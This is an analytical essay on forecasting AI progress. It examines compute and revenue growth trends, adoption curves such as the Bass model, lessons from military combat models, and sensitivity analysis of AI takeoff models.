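|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 98-fold |
| Total computing power, latest year | 2.6-fold | 119-fold |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 380-fold |
| Total computing power, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 390-fold |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 2,060-fold |

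Either the first row or the last is a reasonable input for a takeoff model that multiplies computing power by software efficiency to get the number of AI researchers. The last row is closer to the right input, but it covers one year in which much better chips arrived, and Epoch expects that pace to slow.

### Limits that trend lines leave out

Extending the trend in past chip sales does not account for the supply of memory, electricity or money. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two fairly obscure inputs that limited AI chip production in 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together. Processors were not the bottleneck, so even a careful model of the factories that make them would have missed what limited production.

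Epoch estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in 2025 and got about four times the computing power, so each gigawatt supplied about a third more computing power. If the whole industry gains efficiency at that rate while computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, its need for electricity will grow about 1.9-fold a year and reach roughly 230 gigawatts by early 2031, nearly half of what the United States uses on average today.

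*AI in 2030*, a study by Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, examined the possible bottlenecks to continued growth up to that year and concluded that companies could probably overcome each of them. But overcoming a bottleneck can take time, and a year's delay in building power stations would make a forecast that names a specific month wrong.

Money may run short sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies can spend more than they take in for years by drawing on savings, lenders and shareholders, but lenders' willingness to lend can change much faster than a chip factory's capacity.

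The growth rates of individual companies look even less sustainable. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. It rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Four more years at that pace would take it to $10 trillion a year, about a third of the current output of the American economy. Growth would have to slow before then, unless AI had already made the economy far larger. Unlike a trend line, *GATE* allows for that possibility.

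### How much computing power did Claude need?

These projections start from estimates of the present, which can also be badly wrong. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power Anthropic used to train its Claude models had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new standards of performance.

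Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. The largest run it knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Another year of fivefold growth gives 2.5 × 10²⁷, at least 25 times what Kaplan said Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. The two claims are compatible, because Epoch's trend tracks the largest training runs and Kaplan's statement allows for a few much bigger models. But an estimate of a typical leading model's compute based on Epoch's trend would have been far too high.

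Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 series with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips. After Kaplan's post, he halved this to about 25,000 in a thread that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*. To make the numbers fit, he changed his assumptions about the number format used in training, how fully the chips were used, and how much text the model had read for each of its parameters. Other combinations of assumptions would also have fitted, because one disclosed upper limit can't determine three unknown quantities.

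Such errors carry over into estimates of software progress, because forecasters usually infer software efficiency by dividing effective compute by physical compute. Suppose AI performance implies that effective compute grew 100-fold in two years. An analyst who thinks physical compute grew 16-fold will conclude that software became 6.25 times as efficient, or 2.5 times per year. If physical compute really grew only fourfold, software became 25 times as efficient, or five times per year. For the same research effort, the second estimate implies that the returns to software research, r, are about 1.8 times as high. That would raise an r of 0.7 to about 1.2, which is above the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

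Errors in the public estimates distort the growth rate only if they change over time. If the estimates had always been four times too high, they would still have given the right growth rate. Kaplan's correction doesn't show whether the error has changed, although estimates for recent models may well be worse because companies now publish less about them.

Forecasters who measure models directly, instead of using compute, can get conflicting trends. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of the models' capabilities show no comparable acceleration, and researchers disagree about why. A forecaster could therefore find a dramatic change in 2026 or hardly any, depending on which measure they extended.

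### The Bass model of adoption

Frank Bass published his model of how new products spread in 1969:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted the product so far, and M is the number who ever will. M − N is therefore the number of future users who haven't started yet. The first bracket gives the rate at which they start. The coefficient p covers people who would adopt without knowing any other users, for example because they saw an advertisement. The coefficient q covers imitation, and its effect grows with the share of eventual users who have already adopted. (These are the usual letters in marketing, and this p has nothing to do with the growth exponent.)

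Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If imitation is much stronger than independent adoption, growth is fastest when about half of the eventual users have adopted.

The ceiling M is the number that forecasters most want and the hardest one to estimate early. Multiplying out the equation shows why:

dN/dt = pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

When N is small, the last term is tiny, so early data mostly determine pM and q − p. A modeller can quadruple M, cut p to a quarter of its value, adjust q slightly, and get almost the same early curve. The table compares three such products.

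| Year | Ceiling of 500 million | Ceiling of 2 billion | Ceiling of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 million | 13.7 million | 13.7 million |
| 2 | 38.2 million | 38.4 million | 38.6 million |
| 3 | 81.3 million | 82.3 million | 83.7 million |
| 5 | 232 million | 283 million | 309 million |
| 10 | 484 million | 1.57 billion | 3.69 billion |

(The values of p are 0.019, 0.005 and 0.00125, and those of q are 0.68, 0.605 and 0.60125.)

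The columns stay within 3% of each other for three years, so a company that could count its users only to the nearest few per cent could not tell whether it was heading for 500 million users or most of humanity. With the lowest ceiling, growth peaks just after year 5. The ceiling is much easier to estimate by then, but the forecast is much less useful because nearly half of the eventual users have already joined.

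Forecasters can avoid this problem by setting M from outside information, such as the number of office workers or people with smartphones. This works best for a product that does one thing. With AI, M may grow, because a better model attracts people who had no use for the last one. Bass also wrote his equation for first purchases of goods such as televisions, so it has no term for people who stop using a product, or whose use grows from asking for recipes to handing over half of their job.

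### What counts as using AI?

A forecaster needs a value for N before fitting any curve, and surveys give very different values. Some of the surveys below are a year old, so they are more useful for comparing definitions than for estimating how many people use AI now.

| Source and date | What it counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function | 88% |
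| Gallup, third quarter of 2025 | US employee uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% |
| Gallup, same survey | At least a few times a week | 23% |
| Gallup, same survey | Every day | 10% |
| US Census Bureau, autumn 2025 | Firm recently used AI to produce goods or services | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | Mathematics preprint acknowledges any use of AI | 25% |
| Epoch AI, same data | Preprint credits AI with a substantial contribution to the research | 6% |

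McKinsey's figure is almost nine times the Census Bureau's, although both describe businesses. Much of the gap comes from who answered, since McKinsey surveys many large companies and most American firms are tiny. The wording of the question also matters. When the Census Bureau later asked about AI in *any* business function, the share of firms saying yes rose from about one in ten to more than one in six. A forecaster who joined the Bureau's old and new series without noticing the change would have seen a sudden surge in adoption.

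Gallup's three figures come from the same employees in the same quarter. A model of how many people have tried AI should use the 45% figure. A model of how much AI has changed work would do better with the 10% who use it daily, though even they may only ask it to fix an occasional sentence.

The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI grew more than sixfold in four months, from 4% in April 2026 to about 25% in August. Another four months at that pace would take it to 156% by December. The mistake is obvious here because a share cannot exceed 100%, but it is easy to miss when the quantity is dollars or chips.

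Some of that increase may also reflect more disclosure, as mathematicians may have become more willing to admit using AI, or journals more insistent that they do. The same doubt applies in biology, where Epoch found that 17% of preprints acknowledge using language models. Even a simple count of users can be disputed. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that OpenAI faced questions over its figure of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users.

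### From $20 billion to $100 trillion

Revenue avoids some of these problems because people rarely pay for something they don't use. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. It would reach $100 trillion, not far below world economic output, in six years if it grew 4.1-fold a year, or in a little over nine if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

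After one year, the faster path would reach $82 billion and the slower one $50 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, so the slower path has been much closer.

However, that figure had barely moved in two months, though OpenAI says its revenue is "rapidly growing". There is also a dispute about how to count revenue. In September, many news outlets reported $70 billion, but Axios later reported that this number included the full value of sales made through partners, as Anthropic counts them, and that the usual method gave $20 billion less.

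Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $30. The AI company can report either $100 or $70 as revenue, and there are reasonable arguments for both. This becomes a problem when a forecaster compares figures calculated in different ways.

| Figures used to calculate growth | Growth per year | Time from the later figure to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
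| $20 billion in December 2025, $70 billion in September 2026 | 5.3-fold | 4.3 years |
| $20 billion in December 2025, $50 billion in September 2026 | 3.4-fold | 6.2 years |
| $20 billion in December 2025, $50 billion in November 2026 | 2.7-fold | 7.6 years |
| $50 billion in September 2026, $50 billion in November 2026 | None | Never |

The first row probably mixes the two methods, which alone makes its growth rate too high. The last row relies on only two months, too short a period to show a trend. The middle two rows use the same method throughout, but the choice between September and November as the endpoint still moves the date by well over a year.

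The method matters much less if the accounting is consistent. At 2.5-fold growth, starting from $70 billion instead of $50 billion brings the date forward by only about four months. As with the chips, the forecast depends far more on how long the growth lasts than on the starting figure.

Revenue and use can also change at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If a company's prices fall tenfold and its customers use ten times as much, its revenue stays the same. Under the contract it renegotiated with Microsoft in April 2026, OpenAI no longer gets a share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts its models, so people can use those models more through Microsoft without adding to OpenAI's revenue.

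OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn is weak evidence that the spread of AI has stalled, because some customers may have moved to a competitor. It is stronger evidence against projecting one company's growth six years ahead.

### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A model can improve in months, but to adopt it, hospitals, banks and courts have to change their procedures, retrain people and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They expect adoption to take decades in many fields, especially where errors are dangerous.

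Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains took about forty years, and came when owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine could have its own motor, and managers and workers learned to organise production differently.

The first argument for fast adoption is that AI needs much less installation than electricity did. Most people already have a phone or computer that can run a chatbot. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers and the internet had spread more slowly.

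Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a free chatbot is much easier than buying an early personal computer, and that comparing adoption of the two ignores how much people use them. The same economists estimated that generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. This is a good answer to the claim that AI has already transformed work, but it is less convincing as a forecast, since low use in 2024 may have reflected what that year's models could do.

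Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that adoption could jump suddenly. Fitting today's models into a business takes a lot of tedious work, but a much better AI could join a company as a remote employee does, reading its documents and learning its software, so the company wouldn't have to reorganise first. If he is right, slow adoption of earlier models is a poor guide to adoption of later ones, because M and q in the Bass equation would both rise.

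The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can do the work of adopting AI. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent might rewrite a company's old software or training manuals. It can't accept legal responsibility for a diagnosis or speed up a regulator's approval. Adoption could therefore be very fast in programming and mathematics but slow in medicine, and a single adoption curve for the whole economy would then describe neither.

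The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Many mathematicians began acknowledging AI within months, but few credited it with a substantial part of the research. Use inside AI companies is growing even faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, because spending would grow 4,096-fold in a year. But it shows that a few thousand willing experts can change how they work much faster than a hospital can.

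Those few thousand people matter most for takeoff models. AI could speed up AI research before most firms had changed anything, so even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the wider economy, their argument doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. But if customers adopt AI slowly, AI companies will struggle to pay for computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year, and a takeoff that needs more chips for its experiments would slow down as a result.

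## Which weaknesses do the two kinds of model share, and where does the comparison fail?

Military modellers often use one equation for a whole theatre of war, even though some units fight hard and others barely fight at all. Forecasters who fit one adoption curve to a whole economy face much the same problem.

### One equation for many battles

In *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, Davis (1995) assumed that Lanchester's square law held exactly in every sector of a front, then asked which law would describe the two armies as a whole.

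A simplified version of his calculation has 1,000 defenders spread evenly over ten sectors. Each defender is as effective as nine attackers, so under the square law the attackers must outnumber the defenders 3 to 1 to break even in any one sector. Breaking even means that both sides lose the same percentage of their whole force each day. The attackers make their main assault in a few sectors. In the others, they post one soldier for every two defenders, and there is almost no fighting.

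| Sectors attacked | Odds needed overall | Resulting odds in the attacked sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.25 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The soldiers and the sector equation are the same in every row. Only the attackers' plan changes, and the equation has no term for it. In Davis's fuller version, where both sides hold troops in reserve, attackers break even at about 1.5 to 1 in a typical case and at between 1.2 and 2.1 to 1 under other assumptions. In mobile warfare, where defenders have no special advantage, attackers can break even with a smaller army than the defenders have.

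A square law still holds for the whole theatre as long as nobody moves between sectors, with a coefficient that reflects the plan. Once commanders send in reserves and shift troops, the coefficient changes during the battle, and no law with fixed coefficients is exact except in extreme cases. The attackers then keep the benefit of concentrating if the fighting in a sector ends before reinforcements arrive, but lose much of it if the defenders can break off and hold out elsewhere.

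More detail about each sector would not solve this. Davis observed that supposedly detailed models are detailed only about some things and usually omit strategy and command. He thought a good commercial board game could sometimes be a better check on a theatre model than a high-resolution simulation.

Most takeoff models treat AI research as a single quantity too. Tadepalli points out that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single quantity with separate measures of efficiency and capability.

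Whether more people can make up for less talent depends on the problem. If each student has a 1% chance of solving it, 500 students working independently have about a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, provided somebody can recognise the right answer. If none of them knows enough to have any chance, a million students would do no better. More people can often help make code run faster, because a computer can time each attempt. Inventing a new kind of neural network may require knowledge that none of them has.

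For AI researchers, the single quantity also hides what has improved. Chan and colleagues explain that better software can let the same AI run on less computing power, or let the same training budget produce a more capable AI. If an AI researcher needs half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many copies of it. But nobody knows how many copies of the old AI would equal a more capable one.

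Davidson and Houlden illustrate the conversion with Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed multiply the amount of thinking by 4,000, so the rest of the benefit has to come from greater ability. Davidson and Houlden describe this ability as a lead over the top human expert about three times as large as that expert's lead over a median one. This is a rough picture based on judgement, and the growth equation doesn't calculate it.

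Ord thinks the same simplification could make forecasts too slow. The standard equation describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the amount of AI labour grows but the AI doesn't get any smarter. Real AI researchers could also work on their own intelligence, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound. The model could therefore make an explosion too weak at one stage even if, as Tadepalli's objection suggests, it makes one too easy at another.

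Neither objection proves that one quantity can't work. Davis and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which high school chemistry often introduces with a picture of billiard balls flying between walls. The law doesn't depend on gases being like that. Lanchester's equations might likewise hold in battles that look nothing like the ones used to derive them.

Some evidence suggests that a single number describes today's AI fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each of 179 AI models one capability score, based on results from 38 tests. On tests with more than 25 results, their predictions explained 71% of the variation on average, though they accept that one number can't really capture capability. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that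 used images.

That success covers AIs whose abilities have mostly improved together. A laboratory with millions of copies of one AI would combine numbers and talent in a way no human research field has. Davis wasn't writing about AI, but his sectors suggest a reason for caution, because a coefficient that is right for one arrangement of forces can be wrong for another, even when the underlying law hasn't changed.

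### Whatever the other factors don't explain

Dupuy calculated combat power by multiplying three numbers, which the Dupuy Institute's *Combat Power vs Combat Power* (2017) gives as:

P = S × V × CEV

S is the strength of the force and its weapons, and V covers circumstances such as terrain, weather and air superiority. CEV, the combat effectiveness value, represents human factors, but because analysts calculate it from the results of battles, it also includes anything that S and V leave out or get wrong.

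Supplies are one example. The Dupuy Institute acknowledges that the CEV includes logistics, and that German troops might have a higher CEV if the model accounted for logistics separately. Suppose a German division fought 1.2 times as well as S and V predicted, despite a supply shortage that cut its combat power by a quarter. Without the shortage, its CEV would have been 1.2/0.75 = 1.6. A planner who uses 1.2 for the next battle will be right if the shortage continues, but will underrate the division by a quarter if supplies arrive.

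At Belleau Wood in 1918, the US Marines usually had a higher CEV than the Germans, but the Dupuy Institute found that the value was not very consistent across engagements. The Marines may have fought better on some days, or the analysts may have misjudged the terrain or the number of troops, and we can't tell which from the CEV alone.

Forecasters often estimate progress in AI software in the same way, by attributing any gains that growth in computing power doesn't explain to better algorithms. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms had made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

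*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. The researchers removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. They also compared it with an LSTM, the type of neural network that today's Transformers replaced. Together, the changes they tested accounted for a factor of 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested improvements brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

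They explain this by noting that some inventions help more at larger scales. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in the smallest experiments, but grew to about 77-fold at the computing power used in 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimated that the switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,360, which is much closer to 22,000 but still 6.5 times too small. The exact figure is uncertain because they extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

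Suppose an invention makes training ten times as efficient today, and its advantage doubles whenever computing power grows tenfold. If companies increase their computing power a thousandfold over the next five years, the advantage grows to 80-fold. An analyst who compares the new models with the old method will find that software efficiency rose by 52% a year, even though nobody invented anything in that time. This matters for a forecast because this kind of progress stops if computing power stops growing.

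The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, which is a growth rate of zero.

This adds to the doubt about r, since researchers estimate r from years of rapid hardware growth. Davidson and Houlden's cut from 3 to 1.7 was a related correction, but nobody has measured whether it is the right size. Gundlach and colleagues add that an invention may look unimpressive in small tests and show its value only in large ones. A million AI researchers who could run only small experiments might therefore discard their best ideas.

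Software could keep improving after hardware stopped, even if its gains depend on scale. Companies already have enormous computers, so a new invention could show most of its value at once. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Because the target stayed the same, this gain doesn't depend on aiming for ever-larger models. Kaplan also disclosed that some of the models with which Anthropic set new standards in 2026 used less than a fifth of the computing power xAI had needed for Grok 4. The study by Gundlach and colleagues stops at 2023 and doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since.

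### Decisions that nobody modelled

Davis and colleagues complained that most models of whole campaigns treat war as a head-on fight that both sides continue to the end. Real armies try to escape from bad positions, and outmanoeuvred troops may give up long before their side runs out of soldiers, as many Iraqis did in 1991.

Modellers had a practical reason to leave such decisions out. In the war game IDAHEX, human players decided where to move their forces. Critics said this made it unsuitable for analysis, because a proper model should run from start to finish without people. Its developer, Paul Olsen, replied that the critics' preferred models were the unsuitable ones, because those models didn't represent manoeuvre. A NATO technical centre later used IDAHEX extensively.

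AI forecasters have also had to decide how to handle human choices. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", so they leave out pauses, regulation and war. Before that, the project's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed there would be none.

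A condition like this is legitimate when the forecast is meant to inform the decision it leaves out. A government considering regulation needs to know what would happen without it, and a date that includes a guess about regulation is less useful to that government. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating the pace of American AI eleven days before the August forecasts. The proposals don't contradict the forecasts, just as a doctor can describe how a disease will develop without treatment and still recommend treatment.

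To predict what will actually happen, a forecaster also needs the chance that the condition fails. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes this point about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. According to the essay, a model can ignore such shocks, but forecasters should say so clearly and, if the risk is large, estimate it. When the essay appeared, users of the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37%.

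In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030. Suppose that a war has a 37% chance of happening first and would halve the chance of meeting that date. The forecast without the condition is then:

0.63 × 90% + 0.37 × 45% = 73%

This probably overstates the correction, because a war in late 2029 would come too late to make much difference. The November 2026 forecasts predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which leaves even less time for a war. It also leaves less time for legislation, but a company or a president can act much faster than a parliament.

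A single probability of a slowdown may not be enough, because rapid progress could cause one. Governments have much more reason to intervene if AI improves alarmingly fast than if it improves slowly. The assumption of no slowdown would then fail most often when the model gives the earliest dates. Epstein built a similar reaction into his model of combat, where heavy losses make the defender withdraw faster. A takeoff model could include one too, though the modeller would have to guess how much alarm would make a government act.

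Readers can easily overlook the condition. The AI Futures Project calls its final forecasts "all-things-considered", meaning that the forecasters have adjusted the model's output for factors such as data shortages and possible mistakes in the model. A reader could reasonably assume that "all things" includes politics. A plot of the project's forecasts over time also combines forecasts made before August, when the condition was unclear, with later ones that definitely depend on it.

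The word "feasible" also needs a definition. It should settle, for example, whether a company that holds back a model for three months to fix a safety problem is still going as fast as is technically feasible. Unless forecasters settle such cases in advance, they could excuse any late arrival as a slowdown, much as Epstein excused his casualty forecast on the grounds that the Iraqis hadn't fought. Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by separating two events. Research becomes automatable when AI can match human researchers at the same cost, but regulation or slow adoption might delay companies from actually automating it. Observers could check the two events separately.

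### Where combat is a poor guide to AI

An army faces an enemy who wants its plan to fail. In Davis's example, the attackers benefit from concentrating only until the defenders notice and respond, which is a large part of why the coefficients for a whole theatre are so unstable. Problems in AI research don't react this way when more researchers work on them. Opponents matter to AI forecasts mainly through the decisions just discussed, such as export controls or sabotage, so the record of combat models is more relevant to those decisions than to the research itself.

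Combat modellers could test their equations against real battles. Even with daily records from Kursk they couldn't agree on a law, but they could see that their equations fitted badly. Nobody has observed a full AI takeoff, so takeoff equations are less tested than Lanchester's were.

AI researchers, however, can run experiments to find out what a residual consists of. Gundlach and colleagues could retrain an LSTM and compare it with a Transformer on equal terms, whereas nobody can fight Belleau Wood again with better supplies. Companies could run the same comparison at a much larger scale to test the extrapolation to a factor of 352.

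Errors also grow differently. In combat, losses reduce the forces that cause further losses, and no army can lose more soldiers than it has, whereas in a takeoff each gain helps to produce the next. The table shows what happens if an analyst sets Red's effectiveness 10% too low in the battles, or the growth rate 10% too low in the AI examples.

| Case | Forecast | Result with the correct coefficient |
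|---|---|---|
| Square law, 1,000 Blue against 600 Red | 800 Blue survivors | 777 Blue survivors |
| Square law, 1,000 Blue against 990 Red | 141 Blue survivors | 266 Red survivors |
| AI software, after time for 10 forecast doublings | 1,024 times better | 2,048 times better |
| AI software, after time for 20 forecast doublings | 1 million times better | 4 million times better |

(The correct coefficient is 1.1 times the analyst's.)

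The error hardly matters when one army is much stronger, but it reverses the predicted winner when the two are nearly equal. Takeoff models have a similar tipping point where r is close to 1. Away from that point, the error stays small in combat models but keeps growing in software models for as long as the growth lasts. It affects forecast dates less than forecast levels. With steady exponential growth, the same mistake makes the forecast date for a thousandfold improvement only 10% too late.

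AI forecasters can also find their mistakes sooner. Nobody could test the forecasts for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, whereas the AI Futures Project had reason to revise its August forecasts within three months. With such frequent checks, AI forecasts should improve faster than combat forecasts did.

So far, though, the checks have mostly covered the automation of coding and research, which comes before a full takeoff. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation, because later changes in the returns to research can outweigh earlier ones. He still counts high returns as evidence, but would also track whether they are rising and how long AI companies take to complete each round of improvement. He suggests governments might require the leading companies to report those times, especially for pretraining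 and reinforcement learning.

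## What can a sensitivity analysis show, and what does it miss?

A government that followed Ord's advice would have to choose which measurements to demand from AI companies first. A sensitivity analysis can help, because it estimates how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. An uncertainty analysis estimates only the total. Most Monte Carlo forecasts are uncertainty analyses, so they give a range of dates without showing which inputs make it so wide.

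Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Davidson's takeoff model, summarised 10,000 simulated runs. It separately ranked the inputs by importance, using what Epoch called a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest method, the analyst sets every input to its central value, moves one input to the bottom and then the top of its range, and records how much the output changes. The analyst then resets that input and repeats the process with the next. The results are easy to explain because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved.

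Changing one input at a time can fail when the effect of one input depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose AI research accelerates only if AI both can do most research tasks and is cheap to run. An analyst whose central case has AI that is neither capable nor cheap would see no acceleration from making it only capable or only cheap. The analyst would conclude that neither input matters, although changing both would cause the acceleration. An analyst who started from capable, cheap AI would find that changing either input prevents it.

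Biddle explained the 1991 Gulf War by an interaction of this sort, between Western technology and Iraqi mistakes. A planner who started from an ordinary armoured war and varied only one of the two could have badly underestimated their combined effect.

With more inputs, changing one at a time also leaves most combinations untested. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the possible combinations of three inputs as points in a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never reaches a corner, where all three are extreme. Every point it reaches lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, which fills about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space.

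"Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False" reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, found by searching titles, abstracts and keywords for sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. Most of the papers were about a particular model, not about methods. In 57 of them, the researchers had varied one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model, for which that method isn't valid. In another 125, either the method or the type of model was unclear. The share of flawed papers is 20% if all the unclear ones were sound and 65% if none were. I would rely on the 20%, since a badly described analysis may still be correct, but even 20% is a lot for papers that other researchers use as examples.

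Some modellers avoid varying all of a model's inputs at once because the model is then more likely to crash or give absurd results. Saltelli and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since such failures expose errors in the code. titotal found a bug in the *AI 2027* timelines model in a similar way, by running it under conditions its builders hadn't examined.

### Changing all the inputs together

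In a global sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies all the inputs at once and then works out how much of the variation in the output comes from each. The best-known measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. They use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order index of an input xᵢ is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the output, and E[Y | xᵢ] is its average when xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. To calculate the index, the analyst finds this average for many values of xᵢ, takes the variance of those averages, and divides it by the total variance of Y. The result is the share of the variance that we could expect to remove by learning xᵢ exactly.

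In the example above, suppose AI is equally likely to be capable or not, and cheap or not. Research accelerates only if AI is both capable and cheap, which is one of four equally likely combinations. If Y is 1 for acceleration and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1/4 and its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The chance of acceleration rises to 1/2 if we learn that AI is cheap and falls to zero if we learn that it's expensive. Both values are 1/4 away from the mean, so their variance is 1/16, and the index for cheapness is 1/16 divided by 3/16, or one third. The index for capability is also one third. The remaining third is the interaction, which we can't remove by learning only one of the two.

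First-order indices can miss important inputs too. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one turns the light on or off. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one doesn't help you predict whether the light is on. Both first-order indices are therefore zero, and the interaction between the switches accounts for all of the variance. The one-at-a-time method does better here because it would show that each switch controls the light.

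Analysts therefore often calculate a total-order index as well, which includes every interaction that involves the input. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), a biology paper, gives the usual formula, which is 1 minus the share of the variance we could remove by learning all the *other* inputs. Each switch has a total-order index of 1. Analysts can safely ignore an input only if its total-order index is close to zero.

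The extra work is modest for most AI forecasts. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), the number of runs is proportional to the number of inputs plus two. With 1,000 sets of random draws, a model with 8 inputs needs 10,000 runs and one with 33 needs 35,000. At one second per run, the larger job would finish overnight.

### A timelines model with 8 parameters

One coefficient can move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's Thomas Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that coefficient precisely. Partly for that reason, he spent about 15 hours building a simpler model that doesn't use the time horizon, which METR published in February 2026.

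His equation is a version of Jones's:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β again represents ideas getting harder to find.

Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that they never delay research, and that extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. Human researchers then work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, there are ten times as many people on each remaining task, and at 99% there are a hundred times as many. Progress speeds up by much less, because α is small. If α is 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour makes software research only 2.5 times as fast.

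The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, never quite reaching 100%, and a number called v sets how steep the curve is. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for AI to go from doing 50% of the tasks to doing 73%. The gap between the low and high estimates gets much wider further along the curve. The table shows the growth needed to get from 50% to 99%, and roughly how long AI would take to reach 99% if effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year. That rate is the product of Kwa's starting rates for software (5-fold) and computing power (2.6-fold).

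| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed, from 50% to 99% | Years to 99% if AI can do 50% now | Years to 99% if AI can do 25% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2.85 | 490,000-fold | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 4.2 | 240 million-fold | 7.5 | 9.3 |

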